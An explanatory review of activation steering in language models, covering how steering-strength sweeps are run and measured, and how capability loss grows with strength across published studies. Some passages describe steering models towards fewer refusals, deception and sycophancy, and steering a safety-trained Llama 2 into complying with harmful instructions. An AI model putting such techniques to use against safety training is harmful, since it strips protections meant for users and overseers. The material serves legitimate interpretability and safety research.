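# Steering-strength sweeps and general capability loss in activation steering of language models

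## What is a steering-strength sweep and how is one run?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model runs, the user adds a vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between taking in a prompt and producing the next word. This shifts the output towards some attribute, such as a more cheerful tone or fewer refusals. The steering strength, or coefficient (written α), sets the size of the addition. Very low strengths have no noticeable effect, and very high ones make the text incoherent. A steering-strength sweep covers the range in between by running one model with one vector at a series of strengths. At each strength, the experimenter records how far the attribute has shifted and how much the model's performance has dropped on unrelated tasks.

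Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Outsiders normally cannot add a vector inside a commercial model that runs on a company's servers. Strengths measured on an 8-billion-parameter model may not carry over to a much larger one.

### The vector and where it goes

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is often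 used in this literature, the stream has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. People usually steer by adding a vector to the residual stream because whatever is added stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a vector added at layer 13 reaches every later layer.

Suppose the aim is more cheerful answers. The experimenter collects a set of cheerful answers and a set of gloomy ones, runs both through the model, and records the residual stream at one layer. If μ₊ is the mean activation over the cheerful set and μ₋ the mean over the gloomy set, the steering vector is the difference of means:

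v = μ₊ − μ₋

Most of what the two sets share, such as being English answers to questions, cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is a direction linked to cheerfulness. Steering then replaces the residual stream h at that layer:

h ← h + αv

When α = 0, the model is unchanged. When α = 2, the added vector is twice as long as when α = 1, and a negative α steers the model towards gloom.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau ran an experiment similar to this example in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). They instructed a model to write 500 responses expressing a concept such as joy. The comparison set was either 500 responses expressing the opposite or 500 that the model to be steered had generated from an empty prompt. As a rough check on what such vectors encode, they raised α to 200 and looked at the most likely next tokens. These included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter"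 for the joy vector, and "cheerful" for an "optimistic" vector.

The vector can come from much less text. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations on the single word "Hate" from those on "Love". One pair gives a noisy direction. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the method that most later sweeps build on, uses hundreds of pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* for behaviours such as sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Each pair is one multiple-choice question written twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once in the letter that shows its opposite. The experimenter subtracts the activations at the answer letter within each pair and averages the differences over all pairs. The result is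 still a difference of means, but because the two sets of prompts contain the same questions, their subject matter is unlikely to affect the vector.

### Running the sweep

After choosing how to build vectors, the experimenter has to choose a layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer at α = −1 and α = +1. The behaviour changed most at or near layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) began the same way on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then ran a full grid of strengths on the nine layers around the best one before choosing a final layer. The best layers were roughly 35 to 52 per cent of the way through three of the models and 63 to 70 per cent of the way through the fourth, Qwen2.5 7B, so the best layer number in one model is a poor guide to the best in another.

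The experimenter also has to choose the token positions at which to add the vector. CAA adds it at every token after the user's prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add it at all positions of the input prompt, while Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) add it only at the final token to steer moral judgments in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) varies this choice, with four settings for how often the vector is added during an answer. The choice affects how strongly a model can be steered. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that steering every position limits how strong the steering can be before the text degrades, and that a smaller, better-targeted set of tokens might give a better trade-off.

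The next step is to choose a grid of steering strengths. Raj's runs from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. The grid includes zero because every result is a difference from the unsteered model, measured with the same prompts and scoring. It includes both signs because adding a vector and subtracting it are separate interventions, and one may harm the model more than the other. The grid's spacing and range both limit what the experimenter can learn. With steps of 0.5, a loss that begins at 1.1 shows up only at 1.5. Panickssery and colleagues tried larger multipliers, saw the quality of open-ended answers drop, and restricted the reported range accordingly. This was sensible for showing that the method works, but the published results omit the strengths at which quality dropped.

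Finer and wider grids take more compute. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) tests every layer of each model at every strength on 400 prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and 11 strengths, that comes to about 140,000 answers. Much of the published work uses less compute by fixing the layer early or by scoring multiple-choice questions, which need no generated text.

At each strength, the experimenter measures the target effect, meaning the change in the attribute compared with the unsteered model, and the capability loss, meaning the fall in performance on unrelated tasks. The CAA results on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat are a small example of a sweep. With the hallucination vector, the average probability of choosing the hallucinated answer was 0.42 at α = −1, 0.54 at zero and 0.78 at +1. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the average probability of the correct answer at the same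 three strengths was 0.57, 0.63 and 0.64, with the vector applied one layer later. Steering towards hallucination therefore raised the probability of a hallucinated answer by 0.24 and did not reduce MMLU performance, while steering away from it lowered that probability by 0.12 and MMLU performance by 0.06.

There are two common ways to plot the results. One shows effect and loss as separate curves, with α on the horizontal axis. The other shows each strength as a point, with loss on one axis and effect on the other. The frontier on this second plot is the set of points for which no other tested setting gives more effect at the same or lower loss. Raj uses such data to choose the strength with the largest effect among those that keep capability loss within a fixed limit.

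### Measuring the target effect

A choice probability is the cheapest score. The model sees a question with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour, and the experimenter reads off the logits, the raw scores the model gives to candidate tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If z₊ is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and z₋ the logit of the other, the score is

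e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

averaged over questions. The measure is precise and needs no judge. It also has a blind spot built into the formula, which compares the two answers only with each other. A heavily steered model could put nearly all its probability on some meaningless third token and still get a respectable score.

A judged trait score is another language model's rating of how strongly each of the model's written answers shows the attribute, on a scale of 1 to 10 in the CAA work and 0 to 100 in most later studies. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead ask their judge for a yes or no on 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and call the share of yeses the concept probability. Judged scores are closer to what a user would see, but they depend on the judge's instructions, so texts that score 70 for cheerfulness in two different studies may not be equally cheerful.

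Raj tested steering on both two-choice questions and free writing, and the results differed for some behaviours. Strengths that shifted hallucination in the intended direction on two-choice questions did not do so in free writing, where the judged score rose slightly whether α was positive or negative. A sweep scored only on two-choice questions therefore does not establish how steering affects free writing.

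### Measuring the loss

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on a standard test. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Raj also uses ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (picking the plausible continuation of an everyday scene). How to interpret a drop depends on the scoring method. Panickssery and colleagues cut MMLU down to two options per question and reported the probability of the correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. Negative hallucination steering lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.57, nearly halving the model's margin over guessing, although the paper describes the effect on MMLU as not significant overall.

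Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of one in ten, on (geometric) average. Some papers instead report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. A rise of 0.1 in cross-entropy is a rise of about 10.5 per cent in perplexity. Different models split text into tokens differently, so only changes within one model mean much.

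Perplexity can refer to two different measurements. Human-text perplexity measures how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote. Raj uses passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues compute cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. A rise means that steering has made the model worse at predicting ordinary language. Output perplexity measures how well the unsteered model predicts text that the steered model generated. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) uses this measurement, and a rise means that the output has become less probable under the unsteered model. Turner and colleagues also measure output perplexity, but they score the text with a separate model from the GPT-3 family.

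Output perplexity, which measures how poorly the unsteered model predicts the steered model's text, can be a misleading measure of quality. A model steered into talking like a pirate will have high output perplexity even if its pirate talk is flawless, because the unsteered model assigns such text low probability. A model stuck repeating one phrase can have low output perplexity, because repetition is easy to predict. Perplexity on human-written text avoids both problems but depends on which text the experimenter picks. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards weddings, its perplexity fell on sentences from documents about weddings and stayed about level on the rest. Readers need to know which text was scored, and by which model, to interpret a perplexity reported under steering.

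A coherence score is a rating, usually by another language model, of whether an answer is intelligible and consistent. The rubrics also differ between papers. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) base the score on logical consistency and fluency, and score relevance to the question separately. Izawa and colleagues combine clarity, lack of confusion and absence of hallucinations in one score. Hallucination is also one of the traits they steer towards, so some of what counts as success on that trait must lower the coherence score. They checked their judge against human ratings and found the two consistent. They also found that coherence collapsed at strengths where MMLU scores had barely changed, so whether a setting looks safe can depend on which measure is used.

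### Why raw coefficients do not compare

Panickssery and colleagues pointed out a weakness in scanning layers at a constant multiplier. The norm of the residual stream generally grows from layer to layer, so a steering vector of a given norm is larger relative to the residual stream in early layers than in later ones. The steering vectors also differ in norm between layers. A layer may therefore look best at α = 1 only because that multiplier happens to suit it.

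The mismatch is even clearer between models. *Your LLM, Your Style* sweeps Llama 3.1 8B from −5 to 5, Qwen 2.5 7B from −50 to 50, and two Gemma 2 models from −200 to 200. These ranges are in different units, so they don't show that Gemma 2 is forty times as robust as Llama.

Relative strength, written η, puts them in the same unit. It is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer:

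η = |α| m / r

Here m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the unsteered residual stream. Raj first rescales all the behaviour vectors at a layer to their average length, so they share the same m. With α = 1, an early layer with m = 4 and r = 20 has η = 0.2, while a later layer with m = 10 and r = 100 has η = 0.1. The later layer's η is half as large, even though its steering vector is 2.5 times as long, because its residual stream is five times as long. Raising η to 0.2 at the later layer requires α = 2. In one experiment, Raj fixes η at 0.20 and solves for α at each layer, so that differences in η cannot explain differences between layers.

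Other papers build the scaling into the coefficient. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the added vector is a set fraction of each token's own activation length, swept from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so the coefficient is already a relative strength for each token. Yu and colleagues scale their vectors to length 1, which makes α the absolute length of the added vector, so the reader still needs r to work out the relative strength. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of switching a model's output from one language to another, measures how far the activation moved as a fraction of its original length. For plain addition, this fraction is η for a single token. Many of the settings that worked in that study changed the activation by a modest fraction, and larger changes more often came with unstable or degenerate text.

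Equal η does not guarantee equal effect, because the effect also depends on the vector's direction. When Raj replaced the learned vectors with random ones of the same length, the average target effect fell from 0.124 to almost nothing. Depth matters as well. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the push that a given coefficient produces scales with the length of the residual stream. The same grid of coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model, where that length was around 188, as at layer 22, where it was around 75. At layer 24 coherence collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to the extra force, but if the push grew in proportion to the stream, then η was about the same at both layers, and something else about the last few layers must have made them fragile. Relative strength makes doses comparable in size, but a sweep is still needed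 to measure their effects.

### Onset, peak and breakdown

Three strengths on a sweep are worth naming. Onset is where the capability loss first exceeds noise, peak is where the target effect is greatest, and breakdown is where the output stops being usable. Each sign of α has its own three. An invented sweep for the cheerfulness vector shows how they can differ, with both scores out of 100 and random variation of about 3 points either way:

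| Strength α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerfulness | 20 | 41 | 68 | 79 | 52 | 12 |
| Coherence | 93 | 92 | 85 | 67 | 31 | 4 |

The one-point drop at α = 1 is within the noise, so onset is at α = 2. The peak is at α = 3. If an answer needs a coherence score of at least 50 to be useful at all, breakdown is at α = 4. The cheerfulness score there is still far above its starting value, so someone who looked only at cheerfulness would think α = 4 works.

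In one sweep, Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate talk to deception, at coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores generally peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined. Coherence began falling well before that peak and kept falling after it, approaching zero at the highest coefficients. For a minority of traits, mostly those involving formatting, scores kept rising with stronger steering. In such cases, the highest score may be at the largest coefficient tested, so the true peak is unknown.

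The measured onset depends partly on the size of the test. On 1,500 questions with accuracy near 65 per cent, the standard error of a single score is about 1.2 percentage points, so a true one-point loss can easily be missed. Raj reduces this problem by comparing steered and unsteered answers to the same question, which removes the variation due to question difficulty. A larger or better-paired test tends to detect an earlier onset in the same model.

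A sweep needs an explicit rule for when the model has broken down. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* steers 14 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters along the five standard personality traits, raising α in whole steps in each direction. The sweep stops when the average fluency of the answers drops below 95 per cent of its unsteered value, or when more than 5 per cent of individual answers drop below 90 per cent of it. It also stops if the model gives identical responses for three steps in a row, which catches a model that is stuck but still fluent. This rule is strict, so most of the text may still be readable when the sweep ends. A rule that stopped the sweep only at gibberish would put breakdown at a higher strength on the same curve.

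## What do measured sweeps look like, and where do the curves bend?

In most measured sweeps, capability barely changes at small strengths and then falls faster and faster, while the target effect rises and then either levels off or drops. The coefficients at which the curves bend range from about 1 to more than 100 across studies, largely because each study multiplies a vector of a different length.

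### Early measurements, 2023 and 2024

The earliest papers were meant to show that steering works, and they report tests for capability loss at only one or two strengths. Turner and colleagues tested GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 29,774 sentence completions from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts such as what a salad spinner removes. The right word appeared among the model's top guesses about equally often with and without their wedding vector.

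They explored the upper limit less systematically. They usually searched coefficients from 3 to 20, and in their experience the model could talk much more about weddings before it began to lose general competence. A wedding vector at layer 20 with a coefficient of 100 produced broken sentences, so the breaking point for that vector was at or below 100.

Some of these additions were very large relative to the residual stream. Turner and colleagues calculated that their "anger minus calm" vector, at the coefficient of 10 they used, was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream it was added to, so η was about 10, compared with Raj's 0.20. GPT-2-XL probably withstood this because Turner and colleagues changed only the first few tokens of the prompt, whereas CAA adds its vector at every token of the answer.

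Another experiment in the same paper showed a clearer side effect. It steered OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone. Steering raised the success rate from 18 to 43 per cent, but it also raised the perplexity of the output from 9.0 to 24.2. Some of the rise in perplexity reflects the change of tone rather than worse writing.

Panickssery and colleagues measured MMLU at three strengths (−1, 0 and 1) for each of seven vectors. Adding six of the vectors left the average probability of the correct answer between 0.62 and 0.65, close to the unsteered 0.63. Subtracting the same six lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.61. The refusal vector showed the opposite pattern, with 0.59 when added and 0.64 when subtracted. Three points can suggest that one direction lowers the MMLU score more than the other, but they are too few to show where the curve bends.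 On sycophancy, for example, the target score was 0.56 at −1, 0.63 at zero and 0.60 at +1. The drop at +1 could mean that the effect had already peaked, that the vector never worked on these questions, or that 50 questions give a noisy average.

von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, traced much fuller curves. They steered 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models towards concepts such as humour, creativity and truthfulness at 31 strengths, from −128 to 128 for Llama 2 and from −512 to 512 for Mistral. A second model judged whether the steered answers to 64 prompts showed the concept. For the loss, they measured the steered model's perplexity on 128 high-quality conversations from an existing collection.

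They summarised the two curves with two formulas:

change in concept probability ≈ tanh(bα) + d

log perplexity ≈ log perplexity at zero + cα²

Here b, c and d are constants fitted to each curve, and tanh is an S-shaped function that is almost straight near zero and level at both ends. While α is small, doubling it doubles the effect and quadruples the rise in log perplexity. For example, if α = 2 raises perplexity by 5 per cent, then α = 4 raises it by about 22 per cent and α = 8 by about 118 per cent. The effect has to level off eventually, because a concept that already appears in every answer cannot appear more often. The tanh formula can level off but never turn down, so a good fit over part of the range does not rule out the effect falling at larger α.

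Von Rütte and colleagues also listed the largest strength that kept perplexity below 10 for each concept's best configuration. In Llama 2 Chat it was 4 for creativity and 6 for humour. In Mistral it was 32 for truthfulness, 96 for answer quality and 128 for compliance with requests. At these limits, steering moved the probability of humour between 0.26 and 0.84, and that of compliance between 0 and 0.98. The Llama 2 vectors came from logistic regression, a classifier trained to detect the concept, while the Mistral vectors came from differences of means or from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. Because the methods differed, the gap between the models does not measure robustness.

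Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested whether steering could reduce social biases in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers turned features, which are directions they had linked to particular concepts, up and down. The steered model showed fewer instances of bias but lost performance, according to the summary in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

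### Rise, peak and fall across 50 behaviours

Bas and Novak sorted the 50 behaviours in their sweep into five categories, so they could compare the shape of the curve across categories. They steered at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20. They built each vector from 200 examples by combining each of 20 questions with ten prompts, five that elicit the behaviour and five that elicit its opposite or something neutral. GPT-4.1 rated every answer from 0 to 100.

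As steering strength increases, most trait scores rise and then fall, because an unintelligible answer can hardly express a trait. Relevance and coherence only fall. The categories differ in how high the peak is and how soon the decline begins.

| Category | Examples | Trait score as the coefficient rises |
|---|---|---|
| Style and format | Capital letters, double spacing | High peak at modest coefficients; some traits keep rising |
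| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | High peak at modest coefficients |
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | Lower peak, earlier decline |
| Misalignment | Deception, sycophancy | Lower peak, earlier decline |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Albert Einstein | Lowest scores, with quality falling early |

The average trait scores in the same paper rank the categories differently from the peaks. With steering, personality traits average 90.8, misalignment 71.3, persona archetypes 67.1 and public figures 51.4. Public figures come last in both rankings, but personality traits have the highest average and supposedly one of the lower peaks. When Bas and Novak instead instructed the model to play the part, the averages were 87.9, 69.4, 88.7 and 89.1 respectively. They conclude that steering shifts a model's dispositions well but cannot supply the knowledge needed to portray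 someone like Marie Curie convincingly.

The explanation may lie in which strengths went into each average, and that choice matters even more when measuring how much steering degrades the output. Bas and Novak report a mean coherence of 49.3 for steering, against about 88 for prompting, and a mean relevance of 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. They say these figures cover all trials but don't list the coefficients. If the averages include every strength from 1 to 20, they don't show how the model performs at a setting anyone would choose. A model that scored 88 at ten of the strengths and 10 at the other ten would also average 49. Extending the range to 40 would lower the average, and stopping at 5 would raise it, even though the model would be the same. Prompting has no strength to vary, so its score of about 88 is the coherence a user would get.

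The trait averages do not appear to cover the full grid. To average 90.8 over 20 strengths, personality trait scores would have to stay near their maximum almost throughout, but their curves decline early. If the averages come from a few well-chosen coefficients, the trait and coherence scores describe different settings, and the coherence score of 49.3 does not measure how coherent the model is when its trait score is 90.8.

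Discarded ratings are a smaller problem with the judge. Bas and Novak computed each rating from the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to different numbers, and discarded it if the numbers together received less than a quarter of the probability. If garbled answers lost their ratings more often than clear ones, the curves look better at high strengths than they should.

Even for the same model, layer and behaviour, the position of the bend also depends on how many examples were used to build the vector. For the vegan persona, Bas and Novak varied the number of examples and swept coefficients from 1 to 10. Vectors from few examples peaked at low coefficients, while vectors from more examples kept improving up to higher coefficients before breaking down. Averaging over more examples removes noise from the vector, and noise presumably harms the model without adding to the trait.

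### A sweep that stays nearly flat

The loss can also stay small across a whole sweep. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied how much added context changes a model's moral choices. Someone who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do so for their own child, and most of the 22 models they tested shifted in the same way. They built one steering vector for each of three kinds of context: good consequences, emotional suffering and close relationships. Each vector is a weighted average of the differences between a model's activations on a dilemma with the added context and on the plain version. Dilemmas where the context changed the model's choice more get more weight.

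They then steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at eleven strengths (α), from −5 to 5 in whole steps. They measured how much context raised the probability of the rule-breaking choice on 32 dilemmas not used to build the vectors. Each step changed this amount by an average of 0.022 for the consequences vector, 0.026 for the emotional one and 0.017 for the relationship one. The effect kept growing to both ends of the range, so any peak lies outside it.

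MMLU accuracy, in per cent, moved much less than coherence did in Bas and Novak's sweep:

| Vector | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 67.7 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Emotional | 65.8 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 66.9 |
| Relationship | 65.7 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 |

When Sauter and Schirmer added a vector, accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of its starting value up to α = 2 and then fell more quickly. When they subtracted the emotional or the relationship vector, accuracy fell by about half a point at α = −1 and by 3 points at α = −5. Most of the CAA vectors showed the same asymmetry. The accuracy lost per unit of effect therefore depends on α. Going by the average slopes, the emotional vector produces a shift of about 0.05 at α = 2, with a loss of 0.1 MMLU points, and a shift of about 0.13 at α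 = 5, with a loss of 1.9 points.

Some scores were highest at a non-zero steering strength. On ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, the unsteered model averaged 65.5 per cent, and the model steered with the consequences vector at α = 1 scored 65.7. On HellaSwag, two of the three vectors also gave their best scores at a non-zero strength, by less than a point. These gains are too small to count as improvements. If the scores at eleven strengths differ only by noise, the highest will usually be at a non-zero strength.

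The ETHICS average also makes the curve look flatter than it is. Two of its five parts, on duties and on justice, scored 49.7 and 50.1 per cent at every strength. That is about chance on a two-way question, so they had almost no accuracy to lose. The other three changed much more. At α = 5 the emotional vector lowered the average by 3.3 points, but it lowered utilitarian comparisons by 8.9 and virtues by 8.5. At α = −5 it lowered commonsense moral judgment by 12 points, from 70.8 to 58.6 per cent, while the average fell by only 2.7. Sauter and Schirmer describe the overall loss as a modest 1 to 3 points across benchmarks. That range is roughly right for the averages, although the consequences vector lowered the ETHICS average by 4.0 points at α = −5. Their range understates the losses on the tasks closest to the steered attribute.

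The parts also moved in opposite directions, with accuracy tending to be highest at positive strengths for commonsense judgments and at negative strengths for judgments about virtues. A vector that pushes the model towards one answer label would produce this pattern, so higher accuracy on one part may not mean better moral judgment.

### When the writing itself degrades

Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor measure of how steering affects writing. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the summaries' sentiment, readability, toxicity and focus on a chosen topic, at eleven strengths from −5 to 5. They measured quality by perplexity, the share of word pairs that were not repeats, and similarity to reference summaries.

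In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model steered for sentiment, the summaries' similarity to the reference summaries was stable at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell steadily outside that range. When the model was steered for toxicity, quality dropped substantially above a strength of 1, but the summaries did not become toxic until the strength reached 2. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which had taught the model to avoid toxic text. No strength of toxicity steering alone gave a useful effect while leaving the writing intact.

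Even for easier attributes, much of the effect appeared only at higher strengths. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, average sentiment was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at 2. The topic score went from 0.14 to 0.16 and then 0.25. Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 roughly tripled the gain in sentiment and multiplied the gain in topic focus by more than five, so the curve is steeper here than the straight line in von Rütte and colleagues' formula. Topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 and were lower at 5. Because the sweep includes no strengths between 2 and 5, the true peak could be anywhere between 1.5 and 5.

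As the steering strength increased, the models first began to invent facts that suited the steering, such as happy events missing from the source article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the attribute. The invented facts matter more when choosing a strength because they can appear in perfectly fluent sentences, so anyone who needs accurate summaries would have to keep the strength well below the level at which the text looks damaged. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at strengths that badly degraded smaller ones.

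Adding a matching instruction to the prompt shifted the curves towards lower strengths. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering and prompting together moved sentiment by about 0.5 at a strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. At the same strength, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone. Braun and colleagues still found that it gave the best trade-off, because it reached the same effect with a much smaller vector.

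### Comparing the bends

The table compares onset, peak and breakdown using each study's own coefficients. The rows from von Rütte and colleagues use a perplexity limit of 10 to mark breakdown, which is a stricter criterion than gibberish output.

| Study and model | Onset of loss | Peak effect | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, GPT-2-XL | Not located | Not located | At or below 100 |
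| Panickssery and colleagues, Llama 2 13B Chat | Unclear from three points | Not located | Outside the reported range |
| von Rütte and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat | Gradual from zero | Levels off | Above 4 to 6 |
| von Rütte and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Gradual from zero | Levels off | Above 32 to 128 |
| Bas and Novak, Llama 3.1 8B | Before the peak | Low to moderate, on a scale of 1 to 20 | Towards 20 |
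| Sauter and Schirmer, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | About −1 and 3 on MMLU | Beyond ±5 | Beyond ±5 |
| Braun and colleagues, mainly Llama 3 8B | Above 1 (toxicity) or 1.5 (sentiment) | Between 1.5 and 5 (topic) | Above 2 |

Three of these studies used 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 family, yet their curves bend at very different coefficients. Model size cannot explain this, but differences in vector length may.

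Two of the groups, von Rütte and colleagues and Sauter and Schirmer, also rescaled the result to the activation's original length after adding the vector, so the coefficient controls only how far the activation turns towards the vector. If the activation and vector start at right angles, the turn is arctan(η), which is 27 degrees at η = 0.5, 45 degrees at η = 1 and 84 degrees at η = 10. Going from 10 to 20 adds only 3 degrees. Very large coefficients are therefore less extreme under this method than they sound, which may partly explain why some of the Mistral settings reach 128.

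Where the steering vector is added also matters. In their best configurations, von Rütte and colleagues steered 16 or 24 layers at once, so each unit of α was applied at every one of those layers. Most of the others steered a single layer. Turner and colleagues steered one layer at only a few token positions, which makes their coefficients look unusually safe.

Different metrics probably explain some of the gap between Bas and Novak's steep curves and Sauter and Schirmer's flat ones. An MMLU question requires the model to pick one letter, whereas a coherent answer requires it to generate many sensible tokens in a row under steering. Neither study scored its model on both kinds of task, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from the metric and how much from the steering vector.

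Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems. Toxicity steering damaged summaries at lower strengths than sentiment steering did in the same model, and subtracting the emotional vector lowered MMLU accuracy more than adding it at the same layer. Neither comparison requires converting coefficients between studies, although two vectors in one study can still differ in length.

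## Why does a little steering cost so little?

In the formulas that von Rütte and colleagues fitted to their sweeps, the effect at first grows in proportion to the steering strength α and the loss in proportion to α², so the weaker the steering, the smaller the loss per unit of effect. But these formulas only describe the measured curves, and don't explain why the curves have this shape or give a reason to expect it in other models.

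### Two bounds

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) offered the first theory of the trade-off in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They measure behaviour as B, the probability of an answer showing the wanted behaviour minus the probability of one showing the opposite, so B runs from −1 to +1. They measure helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question.

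The theorem about behaviour needs two assumptions. One is that steering changes the activation at the last layer by an amount proportional to the strength, with a constant λ. The other is linear separability: along the direction of that change, every wanted answer lies at least a margin Δ beyond every unwanted one. If both hold, then

B(α) ≥ tanh(Δλα + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the unsteered score and arctanh is the inverse of tanh. (The paper writes r for the strength.) The reason lies in how a model turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates them, so adding to a logit multiplies the odds of that answer. Under separability, each unit of strength multiplies the odds of a wanted answer by at least a fixed factor, and odds that grow by a fixed factor trace an S-shaped curve. The paper's own proof gives Δλ/2 where the theorem has Δλ, which stretches the curve along the α axis without changing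 its shape.

For correct answers, Wolf and colleagues assume randomness instead of separability. A harmlessness vector has no obvious reason to favour the right answer to a genetics question over the wrong ones, so they treat its effect on the logits of the T likeliest tokens as random noise. These tokens hold all but a share ε of the probability. With P₀ as the unsteered probability of the correct answer, the theorem is

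P(α) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · t(1 − ε)(1 + ½(λσβ)²α²))

Here σ measures the size of the noise, β depends on the question, and t (α in the paper) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how tight the bound is.

Damage grows roughly with the square of the noise because the model exponentiates its logits to get probabilities. Raising one wrong answer's logit by 1 multiplies its weight by 2.72, and lowering another's by 1 multiplies its weight by 0.37. If the two started equal, their combined weight rises by 54 per cent, which lowers the right answer's probability. With changes of 0.1 instead, the combined weight rises by only 0.5 per cent, about a hundredth as much.

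Take a model that gives the wanted answer one time in four, so B₀ = −0.5, and an unrelated question that it gets right with probability 0.9. With Δλ = 1, λσβ = 0.5, t = 1 and ε = 0, the bounds are:

| Strength α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour score, at least | −0.50 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probability of correct answer, at most | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

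At α = 1, the wanted answer has a probability of at least 71 per cent, and the bound on correctness has fallen by only one point. Raising α from 4 to 10 barely increases the behaviour but lowers the bound by another 35 points.

The early gain depends on the model's initial behaviour. With B₀ = −0.99, the behaviour bound is only −0.93 at α = 1 and −0.57 at α = 2, so steering reduces capability well before it changes behaviour much. Braun and colleagues' toxicity steering fits this pattern, because it damaged the summaries before it made them toxic.

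Longer answers lose more probability because the loss applies at every token. If a one-token answer loses 1.2 per cent of its probability at α = 1, as in the table, a ten-token answer with the same odds at each step loses about 12 per cent. The loss is still quadratic in α when α is small, but with a larger constant.

### The test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested both curves on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They steered the base model away from harmful and racist answers, and the safety-trained chat version towards them. They used principal component analysis on 128 pairs of statements to build each vector, and added it at 20 layers at once for racism and 9 for harmfulness. They recorded how often the model complied with 100 harmful instructions and agreed with 100 racist statements.

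In all four cases the behaviour score followed a roughly S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse its sign. This supports the theorem less strongly than it appears to, because fitting Δλ to each curve gave values from 0.5 to 3, while estimating it from last-layer activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. With Δλ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that a model with a starting score of −0.5 will score at least −0.29 at a strength of 2.5, which is still negative.

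In the harmful-instruction test, the model always picked its most likely next token, so its response to any one instruction should flip abruptly at some steering strength. Wolf and colleagues say the average is smooth because different instructions flip at different strengths. The curve therefore depends on the mix of instructions as well as on the gradual change in probability that the theorem describes.

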